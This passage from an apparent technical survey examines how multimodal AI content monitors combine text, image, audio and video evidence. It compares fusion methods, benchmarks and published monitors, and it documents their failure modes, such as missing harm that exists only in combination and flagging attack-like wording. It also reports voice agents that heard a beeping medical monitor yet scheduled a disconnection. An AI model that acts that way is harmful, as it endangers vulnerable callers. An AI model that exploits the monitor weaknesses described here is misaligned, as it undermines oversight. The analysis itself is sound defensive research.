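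Combining verdicts works especially poorly when there are only two detectors. Thomopoulos and colleagues prove that with two equally good, independent sensors, no rule for combining their verdicts can detect more targets than one sensor alone at the same false-alarm rate. A gain is possible with three or more such sensors, or with two that also send a confidence bit. An operator with one text detector and one image detector should therefore combine their scores without thresholding each one first.

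Under some conditions, scores lose nothing at all. If the raw channels are independent given the label, the best rule for the raw data is itself a sum, with one term for each channel:

ln[P(x₁ | harmful)/P(x₁ | harmless)] + ln[P(x₂ | harmful)/P(x₂ | harmless)] + …

Late fusion matches the ideal early combiner because each detector can compute its own term without seeing the other channels, but this works only if the scores reflect the strength of the evidence. A neural classifier's score of 0.9 often doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm, so engineers have to check the scores against labelled data and correct them.

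The mushroom pairs violate the independence condition because, among harmful pairs, the text "Eat the one on the left" always comes with the same photo. More precise harm scores can't help with these pairs. How strongly the channels depend on each other, among harmful items and among harmless ones, therefore determines whether late fusion can work.

### Errors that occur together

Two detectors can also be wrong about the same item. In a permitted horror-film trailer, blood may trigger the image detector and screams may trigger the audio detector. Chair and Varshney's rule would count those two alarms as independent evidence.

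In the worked example, the image detector fires on 10% of harmless posts and the audio detector on 20%. Both fire on 2% of harmless posts if their errors are independent, and on 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the detectors remain independent on harmful posts, both fire on 42% of those. With the correlated errors, the double alarm then multiplies the odds of harm by 5.25 instead of the 21 used in the rule. The sum, including the text detector that did not fire, falls from 0.79 to about −0.59. This is below the threshold of −0.01, so the monitor should have passed the post it flagged at a cost ratio of 100 to 1.

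Correlation also changes the false-alarm rates of the simpler rules. If four detectors with 1% false-alarm rates all wrongly flag the same harmless posts, the "any alarm" rule has a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is lower than the 3.9% for independent detectors. A rule that requires all four to agree also has a rate of 1%, whereas with independent detectors it would produce one false alarm per 100 million harmless posts.

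*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends the rule to correlated verdicts. The extended rule uses correlations among pairs, triples and larger groups of detectors, and it reduces to Chair and Varshney's when all of these are zero. Four detectors have 11 such correlations for harmful items and 11 for harmless ones, and ten detectors have 1,013 of each. Estimating the correlations for harmful items takes many labelled harmful items, which are rare, so most designers would have to simplify. For example, they could merge the scores of detectors that often err together before adding the rest. Even the extended rule assumes that nobody has tampered with the detectors or their inputs.

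### Combining measurements before conclusions at sea

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), an air-defence network that entered service in 1998, avoids much of this loss by sharing measurements. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) describes how each ship or aircraft takes unfiltered measurements from its own sensors, such as a target's range, bearing and elevation, and matches each one to a track, the estimated path of a single target. Each participant sends its measurements to all the others over a fast, jam-resistant network, and they all run the same algorithms on the pooled measurements. One of these algorithms is a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of the target's position and velocity with each new measurement.

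A radar that detects an aircraft too rarely to track it alone can still contribute to the shared track. Measurements from several angles reduce the error in the target's estimated position, and the track is less likely to break when one radar loses contact. A ship can fire at a target using only data from other platforms. Bath and colleagues call measurement-level fusion key to CEC's success, but they work at the laboratory that conceived the system and give no measured comparison with a network that shares finished tracks.

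Content monitors, like radar, can benefit from early fusion when several channels each contain a hint too weak to trigger an alarm. But radar engineers know from physics how to combine measurements of position and motion, whereas a joint model has to learn from examples how a caption relates to a tone of voice. The shortage of labelled mixed content therefore weakens the case for early fusion more for monitors than for radar.

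### Sound that a transcript leaves out

Unlike a verdict, a transcript keeps most of the wording, which is often the richest part of the evidence, but it loses sounds such as the menacing tone in the bus-stop clip. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, describes running moderation on transcripts of speech. This approach let operators reuse text classifiers, for which far more training data exists.

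According to Ye and colleagues, moderation systems for video and live streams still commonly give a vision-language model sampled frames and a speech transcript. They say these systems miss violations when the evidence is in the sound but not in the transcript, and raise false alarms when the transcript contains risky words that the original sound and picture would show to be harmless, as when friends shout "I'm going to kill you" over a video game. TikTok's replacement takes in the audio directly, and the company runs it in more than 100 regions and languages.

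A model given audio may still use only the words. Ye and colleagues found that an audio encoder trained mainly to transcribe can improve at transcription while the full model gets worse at answering questions about the sound. Training on transcription rewards the encoder for preserving words but does little to make it preserve a threatening tone or a gunshot. The labels in *ToxicTone* (2025), a dataset of Mandarin speech, distinguish aggressive wording from a sarcastic tone or a threatening intent.

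### Transcripts and audio compared on the same items

Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, isolated the contribution of sound by keeping a caller's words fixed and changing only the audio. The test, VoxParity, covers voice agents, which take actions during phone calls, so it bears on AI monitors only indirectly. In one of its 183 scenarios, drawn from 14 sectors, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday. If a medical monitor is beeping in the background, the rules require the agent to put the disconnection on hold.

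Mangla transcribed the calls with Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, and the transcripts omitted most of these cues, including 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. Mangla then compared 28 systems that receive audio with a language model that read only the transcripts. When the sound warranted a protective action, the transcript reader carried out the routine request in 58% of calls and the audio systems did so in 41%. On ordinary calls, the transcript reader overreacted in 15% of cases and the audio systems in 12%.

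Those figures compare different underlying models. Mangla made a fairer comparison by running 23 systems on both the audio and an exact transcript of the same calls. Hearing the audio reduced the rate of unsafe routine actions by 12 percentage points without increasing overreactions. But only 11 of the 23 changed their actions significantly more than the transcript reader did. In the disconnection call, the four leading systems all identified the beeping monitor, yet none applied the hold and three scheduled the disconnection. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these four systems' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.04, while perfect decisions on what they already hear would raise it by 0.28.

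Clear instructions narrowed the gap. On calls that depended on the caller's emotional delivery, the four leading systems scored 0.33 higher than the transcript reader when the scenario stated the rule, but showed no detectable gain when the rule was implicit. A monitor's designer can therefore write into the policy how a frightened whisper or a coaching voice should change the verdict.

A richer transcript may also help. On emotional calls with no stated rule, a text-only model scored 0.76 when given a description of the caller's delivery, while the best unaided audio system scored 0.57. The descriptions came from the recordings' specifications, so they lacked the mistakes a real tone detector would make. Still, the result suggests that converting audio to text could lose much less if the transcript included who is speaking, how they sound and what else is audible.

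Most of VoxParity's voices are synthetic, and the quality checks were uneven. Listeners picked the intended cue in 78% of 143 judgements, but a Gemini model admitted 247 of the 309 scored clips without any human rating. The model's judgements had matched people's on only a third of the 61 clips used to check it.

A test of an actual monitor suggests the opposite. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) trained a monitor on written items and on synthetic speech made from those items. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct.

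| Category | F1 on text | F1 on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 82.7% | 76.7% |
| Sexism | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| Privacy | 69.3% | 60.4% |
| Prompt injection (hidden or manipulative instructions) | 96.6% | 95.0% |

The monitor did better on text in every category, but the study's design made that likely. The text was the original wording, so it contained no transcription errors. Avinash and colleagues also copied each recording's label from the text and chose emotions and accents at random. An angry voice could never change a label to harmful, so the monitor learned in training to ignore tone. The results reflect the performance lost in extracting words from sound, but not any benefit the monitor could get from hearing the voice.

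AudioGuard, by Kang and colleagues, sends a transcript to a text classifier while a second classifier detects gunfire, distress, a child's voice or a public figure's voice directly from the audio. Written rules combine the results, for example by blocking a recording when the scores for "child's voice" and "sexual content" both exceed their thresholds. Like the "left" and "right" outputs in the mushroom case, these specific scores let late fusion catch some harms that exist only in combination.

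AudioGuard averaged 87.1% accuracy across seven test sets, while Gemini 3, given the raw audio, averaged 74.0%. Most of that gap comes from Kang and colleagues' own benchmark, where the scores on speech were 83.2% and 35.7%. That benchmark used the same categories AudioGuard had trained on, and a prediction counted as correct only if both the sound and the content labels were right. On the four outside test sets, AudioGuard led by an average of four points. Kang and colleagues' benchmark also can't show how often transcripts fail in ordinary traffic, because they kept only unsafe recordings that a transcript-based moderator had failed to flag.

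Some of the published figures also conflict. Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard scored 89.0% for getting both labels right and 79.0% for getting the sound label right on recordings made with the voice generator ElevenLabs. The first figure can't exceed the second if both describe the same test. The results support adding a sound detector to a transcript, but they don't establish how much better that combination is than a joint model.

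### Frames scored one at a time

A monitor loses the order of events in a video when it scores each frame separately and then takes the highest or average score, because both calculations give the same result whatever order the frames are in. A clip of someone putting a wallet on a table gets the same score as the reversed clip, which shows the person taking the wallet. Scoring more frames doesn't recover the order.

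*GuardReasoner-Omni* argues for analysing a video as a whole, using the example of a step-by-step tutorial for assembling a dangerous device in which no single frame breaks a rule. However, its results don't measure how often the order of frames matters. On XD-Violence, a set of violent and ordinary videos, its 7-billion-parameter monitor reaches an F1 of 95.9%, against 86.3% for GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier monitor of the same size built for text and images. The newer monitor's training data included XD-Violence, which could explain the gap even if it is no better at using the order of events. The older monitor's high score also suggests that much violence can be recognised from individual frames.

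A designer can measure the effect of frame order by comparing a monitor's error rates on the same clips before and after shuffling their frames. If the rates barely change, either few harms in the test set depend on order or the monitor doesn't use it. Pairs of clips with the same frames in different orders and opposite labels would distinguish these explanations.

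## How well do monitors that read all channels in one model perform?

A joint model receives the wording, tone of voice and order of events together, so in principle it can use evidence that transcripts and separate scores lose. In practice, its performance depends heavily on its training. OmniGuard (December 2025) and GuardReasoner-Omni (February 2026) both cover all four channels and start from the same general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-Omni. In an outside test, OmniGuard missed nearly all harm that existed only in the combination of text and image, while GuardReasoner-Omni caught most of it but also flagged many harmless items.

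### OmniGuard's data and teachers

Zhu and colleagues trained OmniGuard on publicly available safety datasets. They report a total of more than 210,000 items, although the counts they list add up to about 250,000. By those counts, about 60% of the items are text, 24% video, 9% audio, 6% single images and less than 1% text-image pairs. All 2,240 text-image pairs come from VLSBench, which contains only harmful pairs, so the training data included no harmless ones.

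Larger models wrote the critiques that justify each item's label: gpt-oss-120b for text, Qwen3-VL-235B for images, video and text-image pairs, and Kimi-Audio-7B for audio. Qwen3-VL does not process audio, so its critiques of videos could only describe the pictures. If the bus-stop clip had been in the training set, its critique would have left out the menacing voice.

To measure what the critiques added, Zhu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version on labels alone.

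| Test items | F1, labels only | F1, labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Images | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Video | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Audio | 63.7% | 65.8% |

The critiques added one or two points overall, but they helped more on prompts that paired two channels. The labels-only version did worse than untrained Qwen2.5-Omni on video-text and audio-text prompts, while the full version beat the untrained model on both and on image-text prompts.

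In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues left one channel out of training and then tested the monitor on it. F1 on the omitted channel fell by 3.4 points for text, 1.5 for images and 2.3 for video, and rose by 0.5 for audio. They conclude that safety knowledge transfers between channels. Another possible explanation for the audio result is that the monitor classifies recordings mainly by their words, which it can learn to do from written examples. Consistent with this, leaving text out of training made the monitor worse on synthetic speech.

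Zhu and colleagues list the same number of training and test images for each of OmniGuard's three image datasets (8,109, 1,999 and 4,571). Developers of other monitors test on 2,037 images from the first dataset and 1,000 from the second. Either the list contains a copying error or OmniGuard was tested on its training images. A copying error seems more likely, because an F1 of about 75% would be low for images that a model had seen three times in training.

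### GuardReasoner-Omni's two training stages

GuardReasoner-Omni assembled 181,000 items and trained a monitor in two stages. In the first stage, the monitor learned to imitate written reasoning followed by a verdict. Qwen3.5-397B wrote the reasoning for text, images and video, and MiMo-V2.5 wrote it for audio. As with OmniGuard, these teacher models were given the correct labels. A judge model then checked whether each explanation was consistent, supported the label and covered all the harmful elements, and the teacher revised any that failed.

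The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. The developers sampled eight answers per training item and kept only the items on which some answers were right and others wrong. The monitor had to judge both a user's prompt and an AI assistant's response, and earned 0.5 for each correct verdict. *GuardReasoner-Omni* gives the full reward as

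R = format × (accuracy − length penalty)

where "format" is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The length penalty applies only when both verdicts are correct and the answer exceeds 250 tokens (words or pieces of words):

penalty = 0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250)

L is the answer's length. A fully correct answer earns about 0.70 at 500 tokens and 1 at 250 tokens. The penalty is always below 0.4, so a long correct answer still earns more than a half-correct one, which gets 0.5.

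This stage mainly shortened the explanations and improved the verdicts only slightly. In the 7-billion-parameter version, average explanation length fell from 280 tokens to 177, while F1 rose from 85.4% to 86.4% on prompts and from 71.8% to 72.9% on responses.

### What the average scores contain

The developers compared GuardReasoner-Omni with specialised monitors and with Qwen3-Omni-30B, a newer and larger omni-modal model without safety training. The table gives F1 scores for judging prompts. "Images" and "video" include items with accompanying text.

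| Channel | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B, untuned | Best specialist with an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 81.99% | 76.85% | 84.33% (Qwen3Guard 4B) |
| Images | 92.42% | 47.43% | 76.13% (GuardReasoner-VL 7B) |
| Video | 81.18% | 45.35% | 71.30% (GuardReasoner-VL 3B) |
| Audio | 86.00% | 83.59% | None tested |

These averages give more weight to larger test sets, and nearly half the image items come from SPA-VL. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 99.6% on SPA-VL after training on other items from the same dataset. If the five image sets counted equally, its average would be about 84%. On the three sets of images without text, it scored 71.1%, 81.7% and 75.2%, while GuardReasoner-VL, which covers only text and images, scored 70.1%, 76.0% and 77.9%. The most convincing gain is on HoliSafe, a set of text-image pairs not among the listed training sources, where GuardReasoner-Omni scored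 92.6% and GuardReasoner-VL scored 74.4%.

The video comparison overstates GuardReasoner-Omni's advantage because of how the developers prompted Qwen3-Omni. On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance footage, Qwen3-Omni scored 0.00%, meaning it flagged none of the crimes. The developers asked it whether "the human user's request is harmful", but surveillance footage contains no request, so "unharmful" is a defensible answer even when the video shows a robbery. GuardReasoner-Omni had learned the question's intended meaning from labelled examples.

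A second test supports this explanation. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed models to act as experts in multimodal content moderation. With those instructions, the untuned Qwen3-Omni reached an F1 of 85% on SafeWatch-Bench, another set of harmful and harmless videos. The datasets differ, but a model that scores this well can probably recognise at least some crimes on video.

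SafeWatch, an 8-billion-parameter monitor built for video alone, is a tougher competitor. Its results are available only as accuracy:

| Video set | SafeWatch | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime (crime footage) | 96.4% | 89.7% |
| XD-Violence (violent scenes) | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Fake Video Corpus (misleading videos) | 79.8% | 57.4% |

SafeWatch's lead on UCF-Crime amounts to about 20 of the 290 test videos. Its lead on the Fake Video Corpus is much larger, at about 63 of 279. GuardReasoner-Omni's listed training data includes UCF-Crime and XD-Violence but not the Fake Video Corpus. A single model for all channels can therefore come close to a video specialist, or slightly beat it, on kinds of video it has trained on, but these results are weak evidence that it would do so on new kinds.

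Safety training did little to improve performance on audio. GuardReasoner-Omni and the untuned model both scored almost 100% on two sets of harmful spoken prompts, and on a third set the untuned model scored higher, 82.4% to 80.3%. The third set is probably a spoken version of the written Aegis 2.0 test, because it has exactly the same number of prompts (1,928) and responses (813). If so, GuardReasoner-Omni scored about six points lower when it heard the prompts than when it read them, down from 86.5%.

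GuardReasoner-Omni's clearest audio gain came on MuTox, which contains recordings labelled for toxic speech, but its F1 score was only 45.4%. OmniGuard scored 43.7% on the English part. When toxic recordings are a small minority, even a modest false-alarm rate lowers F1, so these scores don't mean that the monitors miss more than half of the toxic recordings. Still, the scores show that near-perfect results on spoken attack prompts are weak evidence of how well a monitor handles other speech.

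### OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni in an outside test

Wang and colleagues combined 37 datasets into a benchmark of about 184,000 items and ran 15 models on it, including both monitors and the untuned Qwen2.5-Omni that both are based on. One of the benchmark's tests for false alarms pairs harmless pictures with instructions typical of attacks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. A monitor that has learned to flag such wording, whatever the picture shows, will wrongly flag these pairs.

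The table shows the share of items each model flagged. SIUO pairs text and images that are harmless separately but harmful together. In MM-SafetyBench, the image supplies the harmful part of a request. MME consists of ordinary questions about images.

| Model | SIUO (harmful) | MM-SafetyBench (harmful) | Attack-like wording, harmless image | MME (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untuned | 29% | 65% | 45% | 3% |
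| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 93% | 74% | 21% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, untuned | 37% | 65% | 25% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untuned | 71% | 85% | 37% | 2% |

OmniGuard caught fewer jointly harmful pairs than the model it was built from. GuardReasoner-Omni caught far more, but it also flagged a fifth of ordinary image questions and three quarters of the harmless pictures with attack-like wording. It flagged 37% of ordinary spoken queries and 47% of ordinary questions about videos, while untuned Qwen2.5-Omni flagged 5% and 4%.

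Much of GuardReasoner-Omni's advantage over OmniGuard on MM-SafetyBench seems to come from flagging the benchmark's kind of wording more often, not from better judging how text and image relate. GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 93% of harmful items, 19 points above its flag rate for harmless pictures with similar wording. OmniGuard missed many harmful items, but its gap was larger, at 32 points. These gaps are only a rough measure because the two sets don't match item by item.

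Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, caught about as many SIUO pairs as GuardReasoner-Omni while flagging only 2% of ordinary image questions. So a model can relate text and images well without being trained as a monitor. It did less well on harmless pictures paired with suspicious wording, flagging 37% of these cases.

These results conflict with OmniGuard's own paper, in which Zhu and colleagues report that OmniGuard-7B beats its base model on image-text, video-text and audio-text prompts. In the outside test, OmniGuard-7B caught slightly more of the harmful audio-text prompts than the base model (91% against 88%), but fewer of the video-text prompts (72% against 85%) and only about half as many on MM-SafetyBench.

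Different instructions may explain part of the conflict. OmniGuard caught only 71% of VLSBench in the outside test, although it had trained on nearly all of that dataset, so the test probably prompted it in an unfamiliar way. The outside figures may therefore understate how well OmniGuard performs with its intended instructions. An operator who rewrites the policy or the prompt could also lower its performance.

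GuardReasoner-Omni caught essentially all the examples in VLSBench, but its developers had also trained it on that dataset. SIUO is the better test because it isn't among the listed training sources for either monitor.

### Weak results on video alone

Wang and colleagues also compared how often models flagged harmful requests presented through different channels:

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Video | Text, video and audio |
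|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untuned | 88% | 89% | 88% | 38% | 93% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 86% | 93% | 95% | 26% | 87% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87% | 97% | 99% | 8% | 98% |

Both monitors did worse on video alone than the model they were built from, even though they were trained on tens of thousands of videos or on several video datasets. They did much better when text and sound came with the video. If the text or sound contains the harmful request, a monitor can flag the item while making little use of the video. A high score on items with all three channels therefore doesn't show that a monitor uses all three.

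The weakness may be partly due to how little of each video the monitor receives. GuardReasoner-Omni sampled one frame per second, up to 128 frames, and limited each frame to about 50,000 pixels (roughly 224 by 224), while allowing 32 times as many for a still image. Some attacks show the harmful request as written words in the video, and small writing can become unreadable at that resolution. Events that take less than a second can fall between frames. These limits apply before the model combines the channels, so a joint model can lose evidence at its input, just as a captioning system does.

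### Monitors from Mistral, NVIDIA and Cloudflare

Companies now offer joint models as products, although most cover fewer channels. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced a 3-billion-parameter monitor for text and images in August 2026. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence, and the monitor returns a score. It calculates this from the raw values, z, that the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no":

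s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) paired the same content with different questions so that the operator can change the policy without retraining the monitor. For example, for a text about burning down a house while people sleep, the correct answer is "yes" for violence and "no" for a neighbouring category. The monitor can't answer both correctly just by recognising that the text is harmful.

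Of the 54.1 million training items, 4.5 million include images. For items with both text and an image, Calvi and colleagues wrote separate questions about the image, the text and the two together. They labelled the combination unsafe if either part was unsafe. Some operators apply the same rule to separate detectors, flagging an item if either detector fires. Under this rule, the rooftop photo with "I want to fly" would count as safe, because each part is safe alone. The network can relate text to images, but these labels don't train it to detect harm that exists only in the combination.

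Shieldstral's published image results don't measure that ability either. Its average F1 on three image datasets was 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for OmniGuard. But two of the datasets contain only images to classify, and in the third, VLGuard, the harm is often visible in the picture. Scores on VLGuard vary widely with the test's set-up. OmniGuard-7B reached an F1 of 79.1% in its developers' test and 58% in Wang and colleagues' test.

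NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 safety models include monitors for text and images. Calvi and colleagues tested a later 4-billion-parameter version, Nemotron-3.5-Safety, which also lets operators change the policy. They found it less effective on images alone and attribute this to its focus on conversations. A similar focus could also explain why Qwen3-Omni scored zero on surveillance footage, where the instructions assumed a user had made a request. A monitor designed for chats may need different training before a platform can use it on uploaded pictures.

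The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released Clef-omni in October 2026. It covers all four channels and answers an operator's questions with probabilities instead of written explanations. According to Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper*, the model aligns a video's soundtrack with its frames so that it can relate sounds to the images shown at the same moment. *Meet Cloudflare Clef-omni* (gen-ai.news, 2026) identifies its base model as Qwen3-Omni-30B, which appears in the comparisons above.

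Cloudflare's published scores don't measure that alignment. They compare Clef-omni with two related models on five benchmarks, which cover tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries. Clef-omni scores higher on three and lower on two. The related models don't accept audio or video, so none of the benchmarks can depend on either.

How much a joint model combines evidence also depends on how the operator phrases the questions. In Cloudflare's example, a technician submits a photo, a recording and a video of a machine, and the program asks one question about each, so it gets three separate answers, much like the outputs of three detectors. To catch the bus-stop threat, an operator would have to ask about the post as a whole or write a rule that combines answers about, for example, a hostile voice, an identifiable person and a promise to meet.

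### Why the scores don't isolate the fusion point

To test fairly where to combine channels, researchers would train a joint model and a set of separate detectors on the same items, using the same encoders and similar amounts of computation. They would then compare miss rates at equal false-alarm rates. No such comparison appears to exist for monitors that cover text, images, audio and video.

Training data and the choice of base model can each change a monitor's results a lot, even when the fusion point stays the same. OmniGuard caught 8% of SIUO and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73%, though they share a base model and a fusion point. Wang and colleagues tuned three different joint models on the same training data, and Qwen3-Omni-30B caught 49% of SIUO, Phi-4-Multimodal 23% and MiniCPM-o-4.5 17%. A comparison that changes the training data, the base model and the fusion point together therefore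 can't show what the fusion point contributed.

Comparing versions of one monitor has the same problem. An earlier version of *GuardReasoner-Omni* covered text, images and video. It used 148,000 training items, models of 2 and 4 billion parameters and a reward that encouraged deeper reasoning on hard items. The version with audio changed all three, so the difference in scores can't show whether adding audio helped or harmed performance on the other channels.

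Research on hateful videos comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its classifiers are small enough for researchers to vary one part at a time. For *HateMM* (2023), Das, Raj and colleagues labelled about 43 hours of video and compared classifiers that used text, sound and frames separately and together. Using all three gave a macro F1 (the average of F1 for hateful and for harmless videos) of 0.790, about 5.7% better than the best single channel. This supports reading several channels, but it doesn't show where a model should combine them. *MultiHateClip* (2024) provides 2,000 more clips in English and Chinese. To test where to combine channels, researchers could run fixed encoders once on both datasets, then compare a network that joins the encoders' features with one that combines separate scores for each channel.

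The Hateful Memes results come close to comparing a joint model with separate detectors for images and text. With whole-image features, the joint model MMBT did no better than an average of the separate detectors' scores. Those models date from 2020, and today's are pretrained on far more paired text and images. No one has measured how a modern joint monitor compares with separate detectors that use equally modern encoders.

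### Why joint training can neglect a channel

Giving a network every channel doesn't ensure that it learns to use them all. During training, each example changes the network in proportion to the remaining error, and the channels share that error. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability p, and z is its score for that label (the logarithm of the odds). With the usual training loss, −ln p, the signal that reaches every encoder contains the same factor:

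−d(−ln p)/dz = 1 − p

At the start, p and the factor are both about 0.5. Suppose the text makes the answer obvious and the network quickly learns to use it, raising p to 0.99. The factor falls to 0.01, so the image encoder gets one fiftieth of the initial signal from that example, even if the image contains equally good evidence. The channel that is easiest to learn from can therefore stop the encoders for the other channels from learning.

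Weiyao Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2020) found in *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* that, on a large set of videos of human actions, a network trained on pictures and sound together was about one percentage point less accurate than one trained on pictures alone. They traced this to channels that learn, and begin to memorise their training examples, at different speeds. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) then proved in *Modality Competition*, for a simplified network, that joint training can leave some channels' encoders almost untrained. Which channels the network learns to use can depend on its random starting values.

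Omni-modal monitors start from encoders that already work, so fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a channel completely unused. But it can still teach them to rely on wording or on the mere presence of a channel. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned MiniCPM-o-4.5 on text, images and audio, but not video. Afterwards it flagged 93% of harmful text-video prompts, up from 43%, but also 74% of harmless videos with attack-like instructions, up from 12%. The gap between harmful and harmless items shrank from 31 points to 19, so the higher catch rate doesn't establish that the training transferred successfully to video.

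The same model failed a simpler test in which Wang and colleagues replaced recordings with silence and pictures with blank images, leaving nothing harmful to find. MiniCPM-o flagged none of the silent recordings before tuning and 96% of them afterward. The benchmark is 78% harmful overall, and if most of the audio in the tuning data was harmful too, the model could have learned to treat the presence of audio as a reason to flag. Adding harmless recordings to the tuning data would make that shortcut less useful.

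Any operator can easily test a monitor with blank inputs, but passing doesn't prove that the monitor uses a channel well. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged at most 2% of the blank inputs in each channel, but 74% of harmless pictures with attack-like wording.

Several training methods are meant to stop one channel from dominating. Weiyao Wang, Tran and Feiszli gave each channel its own prediction and training loss, then weighted these losses by how well each channel's learning carried over to new examples. Other researchers slow updates to the leading channel's encoder. A third method, modality dropout, hides a channel at random during training so that the network must rely on the others.

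These methods help when a channel holds useful evidence of its own. In the mushroom case, neither the text nor the photo is useful evidence alone. If training hides the photo, the best possible prediction from the text is a 50% chance of harm, so the text encoder has nothing to learn. Teaching a monitor about synergy requires examples in which only the combination of channels determines the label, such as all four pairings of two texts and two photos.

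Reinforcement learning on hard cases doesn't replace those examples. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers dropped items on which all eight sampled answers were wrong, because such items give the method no correct answer to reward. If the first stage leaves a monitor unable to recognise a kind of joint harm, this filter also removes examples of that harm from the second stage. Developers can count how many text-image, text-video and text-audio items survive the filter, and write new explanations for those that don't.

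## What should a monitor conclude when its channels disagree?

A joint model returns a single verdict, so its operator may never learn that the channels disagreed. Separate detectors expose the disagreement, but someone then has to interpret it. Suppose a video detector scores a clip 0.95 for harm and a text detector scores its caption 0.03. These scores could have at least four causes, each requiring a different response.

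| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | In a dark, compressed video, a hug looks like a struggle | Give the video less weight |
| A broken channel | A software fault attaches frames from another upload | Ignore the video and treat it as missing |
| Tampering | The uploader has worded the caption to look innocent | Distrust the channel that raises no alarm |
| Content meant to clash | A news report shows real violence beside a neutral caption | Trust both channels and judge what they mean together |

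When physical sensors disagree, something has nearly always gone wrong. An aircraft, for example, has only one type and one position. But the channels in a post can conflict and all be correct. Satire may pair a cheerful song with footage of a war, and a journalist may read out a threat to report it.

A monitor can't tell from the two scores why its channels disagree. It needs other evidence, such as the video's resolution, the speech recogniser's confidence or a missing soundtrack. This evidence can help it detect noise or a broken channel, but it has to interpret the channels together to recognise satire or reporting.

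### Mass on sets of categories

Engineers who combine uncertain sensors often use Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976. The theory can represent how much a source leaves unknown. Each source has a total mass of 1, divided among sets of possible answers, and mass on a set supports the set as a whole without favouring any member.

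*Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001) gives an example from aircraft identification at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A receiver detects a radar signal and matches it to a type of transmitter, but several types of aircraft may carry that transmitter. A Bayesian system, which works only with ordinary probabilities, would spread the weight of this evidence evenly over those types, whereas a Dempster-Shafer system assigns it to the whole group.

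Suppose a monitor must put each clip in one of three categories: violence, sexual content or harmless. Its audio detector hears cries that could come from a fight or a sex scene. It might assign 0.5 to the set {violence, sexual content}, 0.2 to {harmless} and 0.3 to the set of all three, which means "undecided". Two numbers then describe any conclusion:

- Belief is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside the conclusion. The belief that the clip breaks a rule is 0.5.
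- Plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap with the conclusion. The plausibility that the clip breaks a rule is 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8.

For violence alone, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.8, so the detector has no specific evidence of violence but can't rule it out.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying every mass from the first by every mass from the second. Each product goes to the set of answers that both sources allow. If they allow no answer in common, the product counts as conflict. For any set Z that isn't empty,

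m(Z) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs where X and Y overlap in exactly Z] / (1 − K)

K is the sum of the products for all pairs with nothing in common. Dividing by 1 − K removes the conflict and rescales what remains to add up to 1.

### Zadeh's example with two detectors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticized this division in 1979 with an example of two doctors who disagree over a diagnosis, and he discussed the rule again in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Two detectors in a monitor can disagree in the same way. For example, the audio detector might assign 0.99 to violence and 0.01 to harmless, while the video detector assigns 0.99 to sexual content and 0.01 to harmless.

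| | Video: sexual content (0.99) | Video: harmless (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Audio: violence (0.99)** | Conflict, 0.9801 | Conflict, 0.0099 |
| **Audio: harmless (0.01)** | Conflict, 0.0099 | Harmless, 0.0001 |

K is 0.9999, so the combination rule divides the only remaining product, 0.0001, by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001. This gives "harmless" a combined mass of 1, or certainty, even though each detector was 99% sure that the clip broke a rule.

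Making the detectors less extreme doesn't change this result. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory of evidence, points out that any positive mass on the third category gives the same answer. With 0.5 in place of both 0.99 and 0.01, "harmless" still gets a mass of 1.

### Replies to Zadeh

One reply is that the fault lies in the inputs, because a fallible detector should not rule anything out. The audio detector gave sexual content a mass of exactly zero, which means treating it as impossible, and the video detector did the same for violence. If both detectors were right, "harmless" would be the only possibility left, and the monitor would be right to be certain of it.

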